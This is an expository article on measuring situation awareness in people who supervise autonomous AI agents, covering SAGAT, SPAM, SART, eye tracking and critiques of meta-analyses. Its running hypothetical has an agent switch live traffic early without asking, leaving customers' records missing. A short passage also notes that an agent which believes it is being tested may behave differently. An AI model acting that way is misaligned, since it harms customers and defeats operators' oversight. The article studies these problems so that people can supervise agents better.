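# Measuring Situation Awareness in People and AI Agents as AI Autonomy Grows

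## Situation awareness and what growing autonomy does to it

Situation awareness is knowing what is going on in a changing situation. The idea belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and grew mainly out of investigations of aviation accidents. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, formally defined it in 1995. *Situational Awareness*, a reference page from the engineering society IEEE, lists three parts of the definition: perceiving the elements of an environment within some volume of time and space, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their likely future status. Researchers call these Levels 1, 2 and 3.

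Situation awareness covers only the elements of a situation that bear on a person's goals. A pilot who does not know the colour of the runway lights is no less aware if the colour makes no difference to the landing. Measuring awareness therefore requires first establishing what a person needs to know to do the job, and much of the difficulty with AI agents starts with that step.

*State-of-Science*, a review of situation awareness in individuals, teams and systems, reports that no definition, including Endsley's, is universally accepted and that the topic is unusually contentious. Endsley's three levels still have a practical advantage because each one suggests its own questions to ask.

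### An overnight migration

Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to a new server before the business opens in the morning. It gives the job to an AI agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal. The agent has to copy the records, check the copy against the original, and then switch live traffic (customers' requests) to the new server. One operator supervises from a screen and can pause the agent or take over.

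During the night the copy stalls. An operator who notices that the count of copied records has stopped rising has Level 1 awareness of the stall, but may take it for a routine pause. Level 2 is understanding that the stall puts the morning deadline at risk. Level 3 is anticipating the agent's decision to save time by switching live traffic to the new server early and copying the remaining records while customers are already using it. Customers whose records have not arrived will find their accounts missing.

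The levels build on each other, since it is hard to foresee the consequences of a stall one has not noticed. But an operator can do well at one level and badly at another. For example, an operator may know that the copy has stalled and that the deadline is in danger, yet wrongly expect the agent to stop and wait for instructions. That operator would answer most questions about the state of the migration correctly but would intervene too late.

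Awareness is easy to confuse with performance, but an operator can have one without the other. The operator could fall asleep at midnight, unaware of what follows, and wake to a finished migration. Or the operator could see the early switch coming but lack the permissions to stop it. Better awareness should improve results over many nights, but one good result is weak evidence of what the operator knew.

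Workload, the effort a task demands, is also distinct from awareness. An operator watching one progress bar on a quiet night has very little to do, and may for that reason have only a vague idea of what the agent is doing. Trust, the operator's willingness to rely on the agent, does affect awareness. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper on people working alongside autonomous AI, treats trust as shaping which information people attend to and accept. Someone who trusts the agent completely will probably look at the screen less. But an operator's rating of their trust doesn't show whether they know the copy has stalled.

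A mental model is a person's working understanding of how a task or system behaves, which they use to interpret and predict it. The operator's belief that this agent always asks before switching traffic is part of a mental model. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which team members have the same awareness of the things they both need to know. The operator does not need to know every command the agent runs, for example. How much the two must share depends on how interdependent their work is.

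### Awareness in an agent, and a second meaning of the term

The operator and the agent can share awareness only if the agent has some. Lou and colleagues propose a working definition of the agent's awareness that follows Endsley's levels: the cues about the task and the person that the system encodes, its internal model of the task and of what the person wants, and its projections of future states and the trade-offs among them. This definition doesn't require the agent to have experiences. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in their review, *AI Awareness*, where they leave consciousness as an unresolved philosophical question and treat awareness as a functional capacity that researchers can test. In the example, the agent has Level 1 awareness of the stall if the stall registers in its processing and can change what it does.

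AI safety researchers often use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of what it is and of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. Human factors writers use both "situational" and "situation" for their own concept, so the spelling doesn't show which meaning a writer intends. Li and colleagues use "situational awareness" for keeping an accurate representation of the external environment and anticipating future states, which is close to Endsley's definition, and "self-awareness" for recognising one's own identity and limitations.

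An agent could have either without the other. It could correctly recognize that it is a language model running on a rehearsal copy of the database but miss the stall, or it could track every record but have no information about whether the servers are real. The two overlap somewhat, because "this is a test server" is a fact about both the environment and the agent's own position. An agent that believes the night's work is a rehearsal may also behave differently from one that believes it is real. Tests of such self-knowledge are a separate subject. From here on, "situation awareness" has its human factors meaning unless otherwise noted.

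### How long agents now work alone

An operator who checks every step needs little foresight, but needs more as the time between checks grows. By late 2026, that time can be very long.

In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude finished in eleven days, working largely autonomously. According to Anthropic's technical report, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics. The final theorem rests on 29,511 theorems, nearly two for every minute of the eleven days. Nobody could have followed the work as it happened, but nobody had to, because the proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. The company with the database has no equivalent check. A program can compare two sets of records, but no program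 certifies that switching traffic at four in the morning was sensible.

The more commonly quoted figure is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains that the 50% time horizon is the time a person would need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. It does not measure how long an agent runs. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

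An agent may finish such a task in far less than a week. This is arguably harder for the operator than a slow agent would be, since a week's worth of decisions can go by in one shift. Faisal also reports that models still fall short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgement. Deciding what to do about a stalled copy as a deadline approaches is a small example of such work.

An agent's reliability also varies across tasks that look alike to an outsider. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of the checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after it has been trained). An operator who has watched an agent check training runs well has therefore learned rather little about how it will handle inference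 code.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Research on human teams suggests that shared awareness lasts because team members compare what they expected with what happened, discuss the differences and correct their mental models. Over time, their understanding of the task converges. Lou and colleagues point out that this works only if the task, the teammates and the goals stay stable enough for the corrections to add up. They argue that AI agents can undermine this stability because agents have what they call open-ended agency, a capacity to select and revise actions, outputs and even objectives in ways that nobody can fully specify beforehand or fully verify afterwards. They divide the resulting uncertainty into three kinds.

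Trajectory uncertainty concerns which actions the agent will take. The agent changes its plan as intermediate results come in, so the operator cannot tell from the original plan what it will do. When the copy stalls, the agent might restart it, split the remaining records into batches, load last night's backup and add the day's changes, hand part of the job to a second agent, or switch traffic early. Some steps also rule out others. Once customers have begun placing orders on the new server, going back to the old one means losing those orders or merging them by hand. Lou and colleagues describe early outputs as carrying implicit commitments of this sort, and they think a supervisor has to learn to recognise when the task changes structure, which is harder than noticing new output.

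Epistemic uncertainty is about how well grounded the agent's outputs are. An agent can write a fluent, coherent summary from thin evidence. Suppose it reports that the copied records match the originals. It may have compared every field of every record, or only the number of rows in each table, which would match even if half the phone numbers were blank. The operator would see the same report either way. Lou and colleagues add that people judge many outputs by whether they are appropriate, and reasonable observers may disagree about that, so there is sometimes no single correct answer to check against.

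Regime uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the agent's objectives, constraints and capabilities have changed since the last session. The developer may update the model, someone may edit its standing instructions, the company may give it access to new tools, or its memory of earlier sessions may change what it treats as important. Suppose that in the spring the agent always asked before redirecting customers, because it had no permission to do so itself. An administrator has since granted that permission, and tonight the agent does not ask. The operator built an accurate mental model through careful observation, but it is now out of date. Lou and colleagues call this corrective obsolescence, meaning that past corrections lose their validity when the priorities behind the agent's behaviour shift.

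Some of this is not new, since autopilots change modes and ordinary software gets updates that surprise its users. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that older planning systems also had uncertain trajectories, but within a set of states and actions that designers had defined in advance. They describe the change as a difference in kind. Their paper is a commentary and reports no experiment, so the scheme's value depends on whether it identifies real difficulties. For measurement it seems to, and these difficulties appear when writing test questions.

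### Why a fixed list of questions goes out of date

The classic way to test situation awareness is to ask people questions, called probes, that have checkable answers, either while they do a task or during a pause in it. SAGAT, for example, freezes the task and hides the displays. Researchers can write probes for pilots months ahead because altitude, heading and fuel matter on every flight and the instruments show the right answers.

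Because of trajectory uncertainty, probes written for the migration the afternoon before may no longer fit what the agent is doing. "What percentage of the copy is complete?" is a good question until the agent abandons the copy and loads the backup. After that, an operator who answers "sixty" may be remembering the screen perfectly and have no idea what is going on, because the percentage refers to a process that no longer exists.

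The probe "Have the records passed the check?" fails in a different way. If the answer key comes from the agent's own report, an operator who simply believed the report gets full marks, even though the test should catch that mistake. To score this probe properly, someone has to examine the database independently of the agent. The third kind of failure appears when the company reuses the test. The right answer to "Will the agent ask before switching traffic?" was "yes" in the spring but is "no" tonight, so a high score from the spring is weak evidence of what the same operator knows now.

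One response is to ask more general questions, such as "What is the agent doing now, and why?", which still apply if the plan changes. These questions are easier to write, but the answers are harder to score, because someone must establish what the agent was doing at that moment and why. The most convenient source for that is again the agent's own account.

Some situation awareness probes go out of date faster than others. "Could a customer's record be missing right now?" stays relevant all night because it comes from the company's goals and doesn't depend on the agent's choice of method. Lou and colleagues may therefore overstate how much the situation changes for a supervisor whose employer wants the same few things every night. But questions about goals cover only part of what the operator needs to know. To stop the early switch in time, the operator has to foresee a particular action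 by this agent in its present configuration, and questions about that go out of date quickly.

The speed of agents makes this problem worse. Lou and colleagues note that agents often revise their internal picture of a task faster than a person can monitor. The agent's picture can therefore get ahead of the operator's. A single test at midnight could show that the two agree, but not whether they still agree at four o'clock.

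The first question is therefore how to measure perception, comprehension and projection in both the operator and the agent while the task keeps changing. The second is whether their projections can then be compared to tell whether operator and agent expect the same situation in the morning and would make the same trade-off between a missed deadline and missing records. Such agreement is roughly what Lou and colleagues mean by projection congruence.

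## How a person's awareness is measured

Human factors researchers have measured situation awareness since the 1980s, mostly in healthcare workers, pilots and drivers. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews covering more than 477 studies, counts 38 measurement tools. They fall into four groups: probes, self-ratings, observer ratings, and physiological measures such as eye tracking. Probes have the most supporting evidence, and the best-studied probe method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley published in 1988.

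### SAGAT step by step

SAGAT begins with a goal-directed task analysis, a way of finding out what a person needs to know to do a job. As *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes, researchers interview people who know the job well and build a hierarchy from their answers, with goals at the top, then the decisions each goal involves, then the information each decision requires. They sort this information into the three levels of situation awareness.

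One goal in the overnight migration is that no customer loses data. One decision the operator makes to meet that goal is whether live traffic can safely move to the new server. This requires knowing how many records have arrived (Level 1), whether the missing ones belong to active customers (Level 2) and whether the rest will arrive before the business opens (Level 3).

The researchers then turn these requirements into probes. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025) wrote 91 yes/no questions for a simulated cockpit task. At Level 1, for example, they asked whether a particular fuel pump was on. At Level 2, they asked whether the fuel in a tank was increasing, which takes knowledge of several pumps and how they combine. At Level 3, they asked whether the tank would cross its limit within 30 seconds if nobody changed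 the pumps. Without that condition, the right answer would depend on what the participant did next.

Assigning a question to a level is partly a matter of judgement. On the same list, asking whether a warning light is red or green is Level 1 and asking whether it is "nominal" is Level 2, though anyone who has learned the colour code could answer both at a glance. *Measuring Situation Awareness* points out that SAGAT's scoring is objective but that experts choose the probes, and that the published instructions for deriving them from a task analysis are rather vague. Two teams could therefore analyse the same job and write tests of different difficulty.

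During the test, the participant does the task in a simulator. At a moment they cannot predict, the simulation freezes, the displays go blank and the probes appear. The displays go blank so that the participant cannot read the answers off them, and the timing is unpredictable so that they cannot memorise the screen just before a freeze.

Published protocols put the first freeze at least three minutes into a trial and space the others three to six minutes apart, with at least two or three per scenario. A freeze should last no more than two minutes and contain about 10 to 15 probes. Participants also do three to five practice trials to get used to the interruptions.

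The researchers score each answer against the true state of the simulation at the moment of the freeze, using the simulator's records or the judgement of experts who have full information. They analyse the results separately for each level or question. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators had lower Level 2 awareness under full automation than under partial automation or none. A single combined score could have hidden this, and poor comprehension needs a different remedy from a display that people fail to notice.

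### How much one freeze can show

Suppose that during one freeze the operator answers six yes/no probes at each level, the number that Smith and colleagues used. An operator who slept all night and guesses has a 50% chance of getting each one right. There are 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. One has all six right and six have exactly five right, so the chance of getting five or more is 7/64, or about 11%. The chance of scoring this well on at least one of the three levels is 1 − (57/64)³, or about 29%. A score of five out of six on projection in one freeze is therefore weak evidence that the operator was aware of the situation.

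Guessing is much less likely to produce a high score when questions have more possible answers. With four options each, a guesser gets five or more out of six right only about 0.5% of the time. Adding freezes also makes a high score from guessing less likely. Over three freezes, a guesser has about a 0.4% chance of getting at least 15 of 18 yes/no questions right. But awareness can change between freezes, so the protocols advise against combining scores across them. For example, an operator who learned of the stall only at the last of three freezes would get a middling average that doesn't reflect their awareness well at any of the three.

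Smith and colleagues averaged scores over three successive freezes anyway, because single scores were too noisy. The freezes came 1.5 to 2.5 minutes apart, so each averaged score covers about six minutes of work. To adjust for difficulty, they marked each answer 1 if right or 0 if wrong, then subtracted the share of participants who got that question right. If 90% of participants get a question right, a correct answer scores 0.1 and a wrong answer scores −0.9.

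Guessing also inflates raw scores. Someone who knows *k* of the six answers and guesses the rest will score *k* + (6 − *k*)/2 on average. Participants in this experiment averaged 4.87 out of 6, which on that assumption means they knew about 3.7 of the answers. The assumption is too simple, since people can also be confidently wrong. An operator who is sure the copy is still running will get every probe about the stall wrong, and may score below a guesser. This difference is useful to know because a person with a false belief is less likely to check than one who knows they have lost track.

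### Asking while the task continues

Freezing a real migration to question the operator would add to the delay. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) instead asks questions while the displays stay on and the task continues. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when they have a moment. Researchers record how long the operator takes to answer correctly, because they reason that someone who knows where to find a fact is nearly as well placed as someone who remembers it. An operator who finds the record count in two seconds probably understands the job better than one who has to search through five windows.

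But response time also depends on how busy a person is, and Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) found that SPAM scores correlate with workload. She argues that letting people postpone a question adds a bias, because they answer in quiet moments and the test misses the busy ones. In the migration, it would miss the moments when the operator was trying to work out why the copy had stalled. Some researchers instead build real-time probes into the task, such as a phone call from a colleague asking how the copy is going.

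Researchers disagree about whether probes disturb the task. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley reported two studies of the freeze technique and concluded that it was not intrusive. In her 2021 meta-analysis, none of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT harmed performance or workload, while 6 of the 15 SPAM studies found some harm. A possible explanation is that SAGAT freezes the task, so nothing can go wrong in it while the person answers, whereas SPAM asks a question while the task continues. But one construction study found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT, and participants in some studies have complained about the freezes.

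Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, raised a different objection in 1995, that a question may prompt people to remember something, or to treat it as important, when they otherwise wouldn't have. An operator who is asked whether any customer's record could be missing will probably look into it after the freeze. Performance might then stay the same or even improve, so the finding that SAGAT doesn't harm performance doesn't rule out this effect. *Measuring Situation Awareness* treats the objection as unresolved. As a precaution, testers can give some operators no probes and compare their behavior with that of the others. They can also put less trust in answers from later freezes, when earlier questions may already have directed people's attention.

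### What the sensitivity figures mean

Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis covered 243 studies and is the main evidence for preferring SAGAT. It reports that SAGAT detected a difference in awareness that researchers had expected, such as one between an old display and a new one, in 94% of the studies that used it as intended. This percentage, called sensitivity, was 73% for real-time probes and 64% for SPAM.

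The 94% comes from 64 studies that froze the task, analysed the results by level or by question, and had enough participants. Across all 152 SAGAT studies, the figure was 85.5%. Some of the other studies asked questions only at the end of a trial, used only one or two freezes, or combined all the answers into one score, which is a reason to be cautious about shortening the procedure.

The comparison with SPAM is harder to interpret, because whether a study detects a difference depends on the size of the difference and the number of participants as well as on how good the measure is. If SPAM researchers tended to look for smaller differences, SPAM's percentage would be lower even if it were just as good. The calculation also assumes that each expected difference was real. If studies that found nothing were less likely to be published, all three percentages are too high.

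### Do better scores go with better performance?

A company that pays for awareness tests presumably wants fewer failed migrations, so it matters whether the scores predict performance. Endsley reported in a meta-analysis that probe scores predict it well, with mean correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) argue in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that her method made such results almost inevitable.

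Endsley gave each paper a predictiveness score of 1 if it contained at least one statistically significant positive correlation between awareness and performance, and 0.5 if the best result was marginally significant. A paper with one significant positive correlation out of ten therefore scored the same as a paper with ten out of ten. The median paper had 24 participants and three correlations for each awareness measure. Bakdash and colleagues calculate that with a true correlation of 0.29, a single test on 24 people has a 41% chance of reaching significance. If the three tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79%. Even if awareness had no relationship with performance, about 14% of such papers would score 1.

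Endsley averaged only the correlations that were significant or marginally significant. With 24 participants, a correlation must be at least about 0.27 to be marginally significant on the one-tailed test she used, so the average for papers of that size could not be lower. Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the 46 papers and found 241 reported correlations, 124 of which Endsley's filter excludes. They estimated a mean of 0.29 using all 241, compared with an overall mean of 0.46 with the filter applied.

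Endsley justifies this by arguing that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, and that most studies record only a few measures. She has a point, since knowing which records are missing shouldn't affect how quickly the operator answers email, and a weak correlation between those two wouldn't count against SAGAT. But she used the results to decide which pairs of awareness and performance measures were relevant. As Bakdash and colleagues note, one could just as easily declare only the non-significant results relevant and conclude that awareness doesn't matter. It would be better to decide which pairs are relevant before looking at the data.

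A larger meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) covered 678 correlations from 77 papers and ten measures of awareness. The mean correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, which means that awareness scores account for roughly 7% of the variation in performance (0.26 squared). Individual results could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings better awareness goes with slightly worse performance, and in others it is strongly associated with better performance. Bakdash's team concludes that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

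The correlation may look weak partly because the tests are noisy. If half the variation in awareness scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.37 would show up as 0.26. There is little evidence on how noisy probe scores are. In one study of nursing students, SAGAT's internal consistency (how far answers to different questions rise and fall together) ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. Low consistency isn't necessarily a defect, because a person can know about the stall without knowing who has permission to switch traffic, but it does mean that a total score may not measure any one thing very well.

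*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 265 effects from 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. Of the seven factors it linked to awareness, task type had the strongest association, which is a reason to be careful about applying results from cockpits to someone supervising software.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends SAGAT as current best practice, but acknowledges that all the evidence it found for SAGAT's validity came from Endsley's own reviews. Those reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many different researchers, which partly eases this concern. But researchers often validate other tools by checking whether they agree with SAGAT, which biases comparisons in SAGAT's favour. Probes in published studies may also be better than the ones a company would write for itself. The current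 evidence that SAGAT measures what people know is much stronger than the evidence that it predicts how well they will perform.

### Ratings by the person and by an observer

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, takes a few minutes after the task and needs no simulator. People rate their understanding of the situation, the demand it placed on their attention, and the supply of attention they had available. The usual formula is

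SART score = understanding − (demand − supply).

Suppose that after a quiet night the operator rates understanding at 5, demand at 2 and supply at 5, which gives a score of 8. After a busy night, the operator rates understanding and supply the same but demand at 6, and the score falls to 4. Critics argue that SART largely measures workload because the score can halve like this while reported understanding stays the same.

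Even the understanding rating is limited, because people cannot report what they don't know they have missed. An operator who never noticed the stall has no reason to give a low rating. Most studies that compared SART with probes found no significant correlation, though a few found moderate ones. One study used QUASA, a method that combines factual probes with people's confidence in each answer. SART ratings rose with confidence but fell with accuracy. Ratings can also depend on the outcome, so the operator who fell asleep at midnight and woke to a finished migration might give a high rating.

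Confidence is still worth measuring for its own sake. An operator who is unsure will probably check the logs, unlike one who is wrong but certain. Self-ratings are most useful when testers can compare them with probe results. Green and colleagues report that operational tests of military systems nevertheless measure awareness mainly through surveys, and they warn against relying on surveys when awareness is a critical part of the system's purpose.

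An expert can instead watch someone work and score behaviour that seems to reflect awareness, such as scanning the right instruments or warning colleagues about a problem. This is common in hospitals, where awareness is one of several skills on rating forms for surgeons and anaesthetists. On some of these forms, observers agree less about awareness than about the other skills, probably because they can see teamwork but have to infer what someone knows. In one study, observers' ratings correlated with SAGAT scores, but it had only 14 infantry participants.

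Chang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Assessment of Bystander's Situation Awareness in Drone-Assisted First Aid*, tried to automate the assessment of situation awareness. They filmed students without medical training as they gave a mannequin an overdose treatment delivered by drone. They cut 11 videos into 110 clips of 30 seconds, and two experts rated each clip from 1 to 5 for perception, comprehension and projection. The researchers trained a model to predict these ratings from the person's posture and position and from the distances between people and objects. The experts gave only one set of ratings per clip, so the researchers used linear interpolation to estimate ratings for the frames in between.

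A model trained this way can at best reproduce the experts' opinions, including their mistakes. It would be even less suited to the database operator, who sits still in front of a screen. An observer who saw the operator frown at a progress bar could hardly tell whether the operator foresees that traffic will switch early.

Green and colleagues suggest measuring awareness through reports that people already make as part of their work. Soldiers, for example, have to report specified facts about the enemy and the terrain to their commanders. A tester who knows the truth can calculate what share of these facts the soldiers reported, how many reports were correct and how long they took. Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated the idea yet. A company could do something similar with an operator's handover notes, although the operator may know a fact and not write it down.

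### Eyes, brains and hearts

Physiological measures provide a continuous record without interrupting the person. The most common is eye tracking, which records where a person looked and for how long. It mainly measures Level 1, and does so imperfectly, since people can look at a number without taking it in. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 articles that compared physiological measures with direct measures of awareness. Measures of deliberate looking, such as how long people looked at an area, correlated with awareness scores in some studies, but blink rate and pupil size did not.

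Ten of the articles used SAGAT or a variant of it, and four of those found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure. Bakdash and colleagues criticised the same generous "at least one" criterion in Endsley's work, so four out of ten may overstate how well eye tracking measures situation awareness. Three studies used EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp, and all three found positive correlations. Results for heart measures were mixed. Heart rate also changes with workload and stress, so an operator's heart could be racing because they understand how serious the stall is or because they don't know what is happening.

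Smith and colleagues ran a more demanding test, asking whether a model can predict probe scores from physiological signals in data it has not seen. Their 31 participants each spent 24 minutes on the simulated cockpit task, with 12 freezes. They wore six kinds of sensor, which recorded eye movements, EEG, blood oxygen at the front of the brain, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. The researchers measured success with Q², the share of variation in the unseen scores that the model explains. A Q² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means they are worse than that.

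| Signals used | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sensors in one model | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Six separate models, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Eye tracking only | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| EEG only | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Eye tracking and EEG, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

As a check, the researchers shuffled the awareness scores 50 times and trained new models on the shuffled data. None did as well as the models trained on the real scores, so the signals seem to carry some information about awareness. Oddly, eye tracking predicted projection better than perception, although it is usually thought of as a Level 1 measure. Perhaps people look around differently when they anticipate a problem. The eye tracker would then be detecting a habit that accompanies projection, but it wouldn't show what the person expects to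 happen.

The models would probably perform somewhat worse in practice than these results suggest. Every participant contributed data to both the training set and the test set, so the experiment does not show how well a model would work on a new person. The scores were also running averages over three freezes, and neighbouring averages share two freezes, so the test scores were not entirely unseen. Smith and colleagues think the predictions may not yet be good enough for real-time use. The best model left about half of the variation in total scores unexplained.

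*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that follows a person around a house and estimates where that person believes each object is. The robot keeps one map of the objects for itself and another for the person's beliefs. It updates the second map by inferring which objects the person could have seen from their position and the direction of their body. If someone moves a cup while the person is in another room, the robot changes its own map but leaves the cup in its old place on the person's map.

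The researchers tested this in a simulated house after moving most of the objects. To measure error, they paired objects of the same type on the estimated map and the person's actual belief map in the way that minimised the total distance between pairs, then divided that distance by the number of objects. The mean error was about 0.36 metres per object. Giving the robot perfect information about objects and people did not reduce the error, and the researchers attribute more than a third of it to the simulator.

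The person was simulated too, with perfect perception, and believed everything that came into view. Real people overlook things, so the experiment shows only that the robot can track what a person could have seen. For the database operator, software could record which windows were open and when the record count stopped rising. Those records could show that an operator had no way of knowing about the stall because the relevant window was closed, but not whether an operator with the window open had noticed it. The method also covers only Level 1, and the operator's most dangerous mistake in the example is at Level 3.

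### Is there one thing to measure?

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness is a distinct thing. Sarter and Woods wrote in 1995 that it is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". On this view, researchers would learn more by studying attention, memory and reasoning directly. John Flach, also in 1995, warned of circular explanations, in which investigators infer from a pilot's mistake that the pilot lost situation awareness, then use that loss to explain the mistake. In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called the concept a folk model. They argued that it replaces one broad label with another and doesn't specify a mechanism that an experiment could refute.

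Endsley replies that situation awareness is a state of knowledge, distinct from the processes that produce it and the performance that may follow. She argues that researchers can measure it separately from both. Her 2021 meta-analysis found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which is some evidence that SAGAT isn't just a memory test.

This reply seems to answer Flach's objection, at least when researchers use probes. If a freeze at two in the morning shows that the operator doesn't know about the stall, that finding doesn't depend on the trouble at four. The explanation is no longer circular, because the operator might still get through the night without trouble. Flach's criticism still applies to accident reports that diagnose lost awareness afterwards without such a record.

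Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is harder to dismiss. Good performance after high scores counts as support for the theory, but defenders can explain away bad performance after high scores by saying that the link is only probabilistic or that the study measured the wrong kind of performance. Both explanations are sometimes correct, but if defenders can always use them, no result can count against the theory. Bakdash and colleagues had the same concern about filtering results by significance. Researchers could avoid the problem by stating beforehand which kind of awareness should matter for which outcome and how strong a correlation they expect.

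The probes can be useful even if Sarter and Woods are right about the label. A company can ask whether its operator knows that 40,000 records are missing without having a theory of awareness, but it needs one to combine that answer with 17 others into a single number and call the result the operator's awareness. Separate scores for each level, or even each question, depend less on the theory than a total does.

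Researchers also disagree about whose awareness to measure. Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and others have developed a distributed view, in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people, tools and displays. For example, an operator may not know the record count because an alarm will sound if it stops rising. SAGAT, which blanks the screens, would count this as a gap in the operator's knowledge. SPAM, which leaves them on, would give the operator some credit for being able to look up the count, but neither method would show whether the alarm worked.

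Dekker also worries that organisations use "loss of situation awareness" to blame people after an accident. If the agent switched traffic early and customers lost their accounts, the company could write that the operator had lost situation awareness and investigate no further. Answers to probes from earlier that night would be more useful, because the company could compare them with what was on the screen and find out whether the operator had missed the information or never had it.

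## What an operator of an autonomous agent needs to know

The operator of the overnight migration has to follow both the migration and the agent carrying it out. Pilots have had a similar problem since cockpits became automated. In a 2000 presentation, SA Technologies, the consulting firm Endsley founded, described it as maintaining awareness of both the state of the automation and the state of the system. One of its examples was an Airbus A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but, because the autopilot was in a different mode, set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

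An autopilot has a fixed list of modes, so a tester can ask the pilot which one is active and check the answer against the aircraft's records. An agent that works out its method as it goes has no such list, so the tester has to decide which facts about the agent to ask the operator for.

### Losing track of work that someone else is doing

People stay informed about a job by doing it. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to make recommendations or decisions. When the system failed and people had to take over, low awareness was associated with slower decisions. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from a shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it. In the migration, an operator has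 to know which records are missing to choose which ones to copy next, but can watch the agent choose without knowing this.

"More automation" can mean several things, because a machine can monitor displays, generate options, select one or carry it out. In a 1999 experiment with 30 people, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and David Kaber divided these functions between person and machine in different ways and included several automation failures. As long as nothing went wrong, people did best when the machine carried out the actions, but leaving this to the machine made it harder for them to recover from a failure. In 2004 Kaber and Endsley found that intermediate levels of automation improved people's awareness but didn't improve their performance or reduce their workload.

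In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that as automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. The migration agent is well past that point, since it both selects and carries out its actions.

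Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning did not find this trade-off among professional operators in realistic simulations of nuclear control rooms. They concluded that it may not carry over from simple laboratory tasks to complex work. Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiments had not properly tested the trade-off. Professional operators have years of training on a plant that changes little, while someone supervising an agent may have a few weeks' experience with a system that changed recently. So even if Jamieson and Skraaning are right about control rooms, the laboratory results are probably a better guide to supervising an agent, although the automation in those studies could not rewrite its own plan.

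The setting of a test may also affect an operator's workload and thinking. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) gave 28 people the same job of protecting computer servers with the help of patrol robots, either in real buildings or in a simulated copy of them. Workload differed significantly between the two settings. Interviews and think-aloud recordings also showed differences in people's strategies, their mental models of the robots and the kind of trust they had in them. A company that tests its operator in a rehearsal should therefore be careful about assuming that the operator will think about the agent in the same way in real use.

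### Three accounts of what to follow

Lou and colleagues revise all three levels of awareness for people who supervise agents. At Level 1, the operator has to notice when the plan has changed or a step has committed the company to something hard to undo. A human colleague will usually mention a change of plan, because people expect that of each other. An agent's change of plan may show up only as a small difference on the screen, or may happen in background reasoning that the operator can only partly see. A log entry reading "restore started" looks much like the entries above it, but it could mean that the agent has given up on the copy and is loading last night's backup.

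At Level 2, the operator has to understand how the agent has divided up the task, how the parts depend on each other and whether the division still serves the company's goals. If the agent has put active customers' records in one batch and everyone else's in another, an operator who thinks there is only one batch will take "batch complete" to mean that the copy is complete. Lou and colleagues warn that such a mistake may cause no visible error at the time but can distort what the person expects later. They cite research in which early advice from an algorithm anchored people's reasoning and made them less likely to look for corrections, even when the advice was imperfect.

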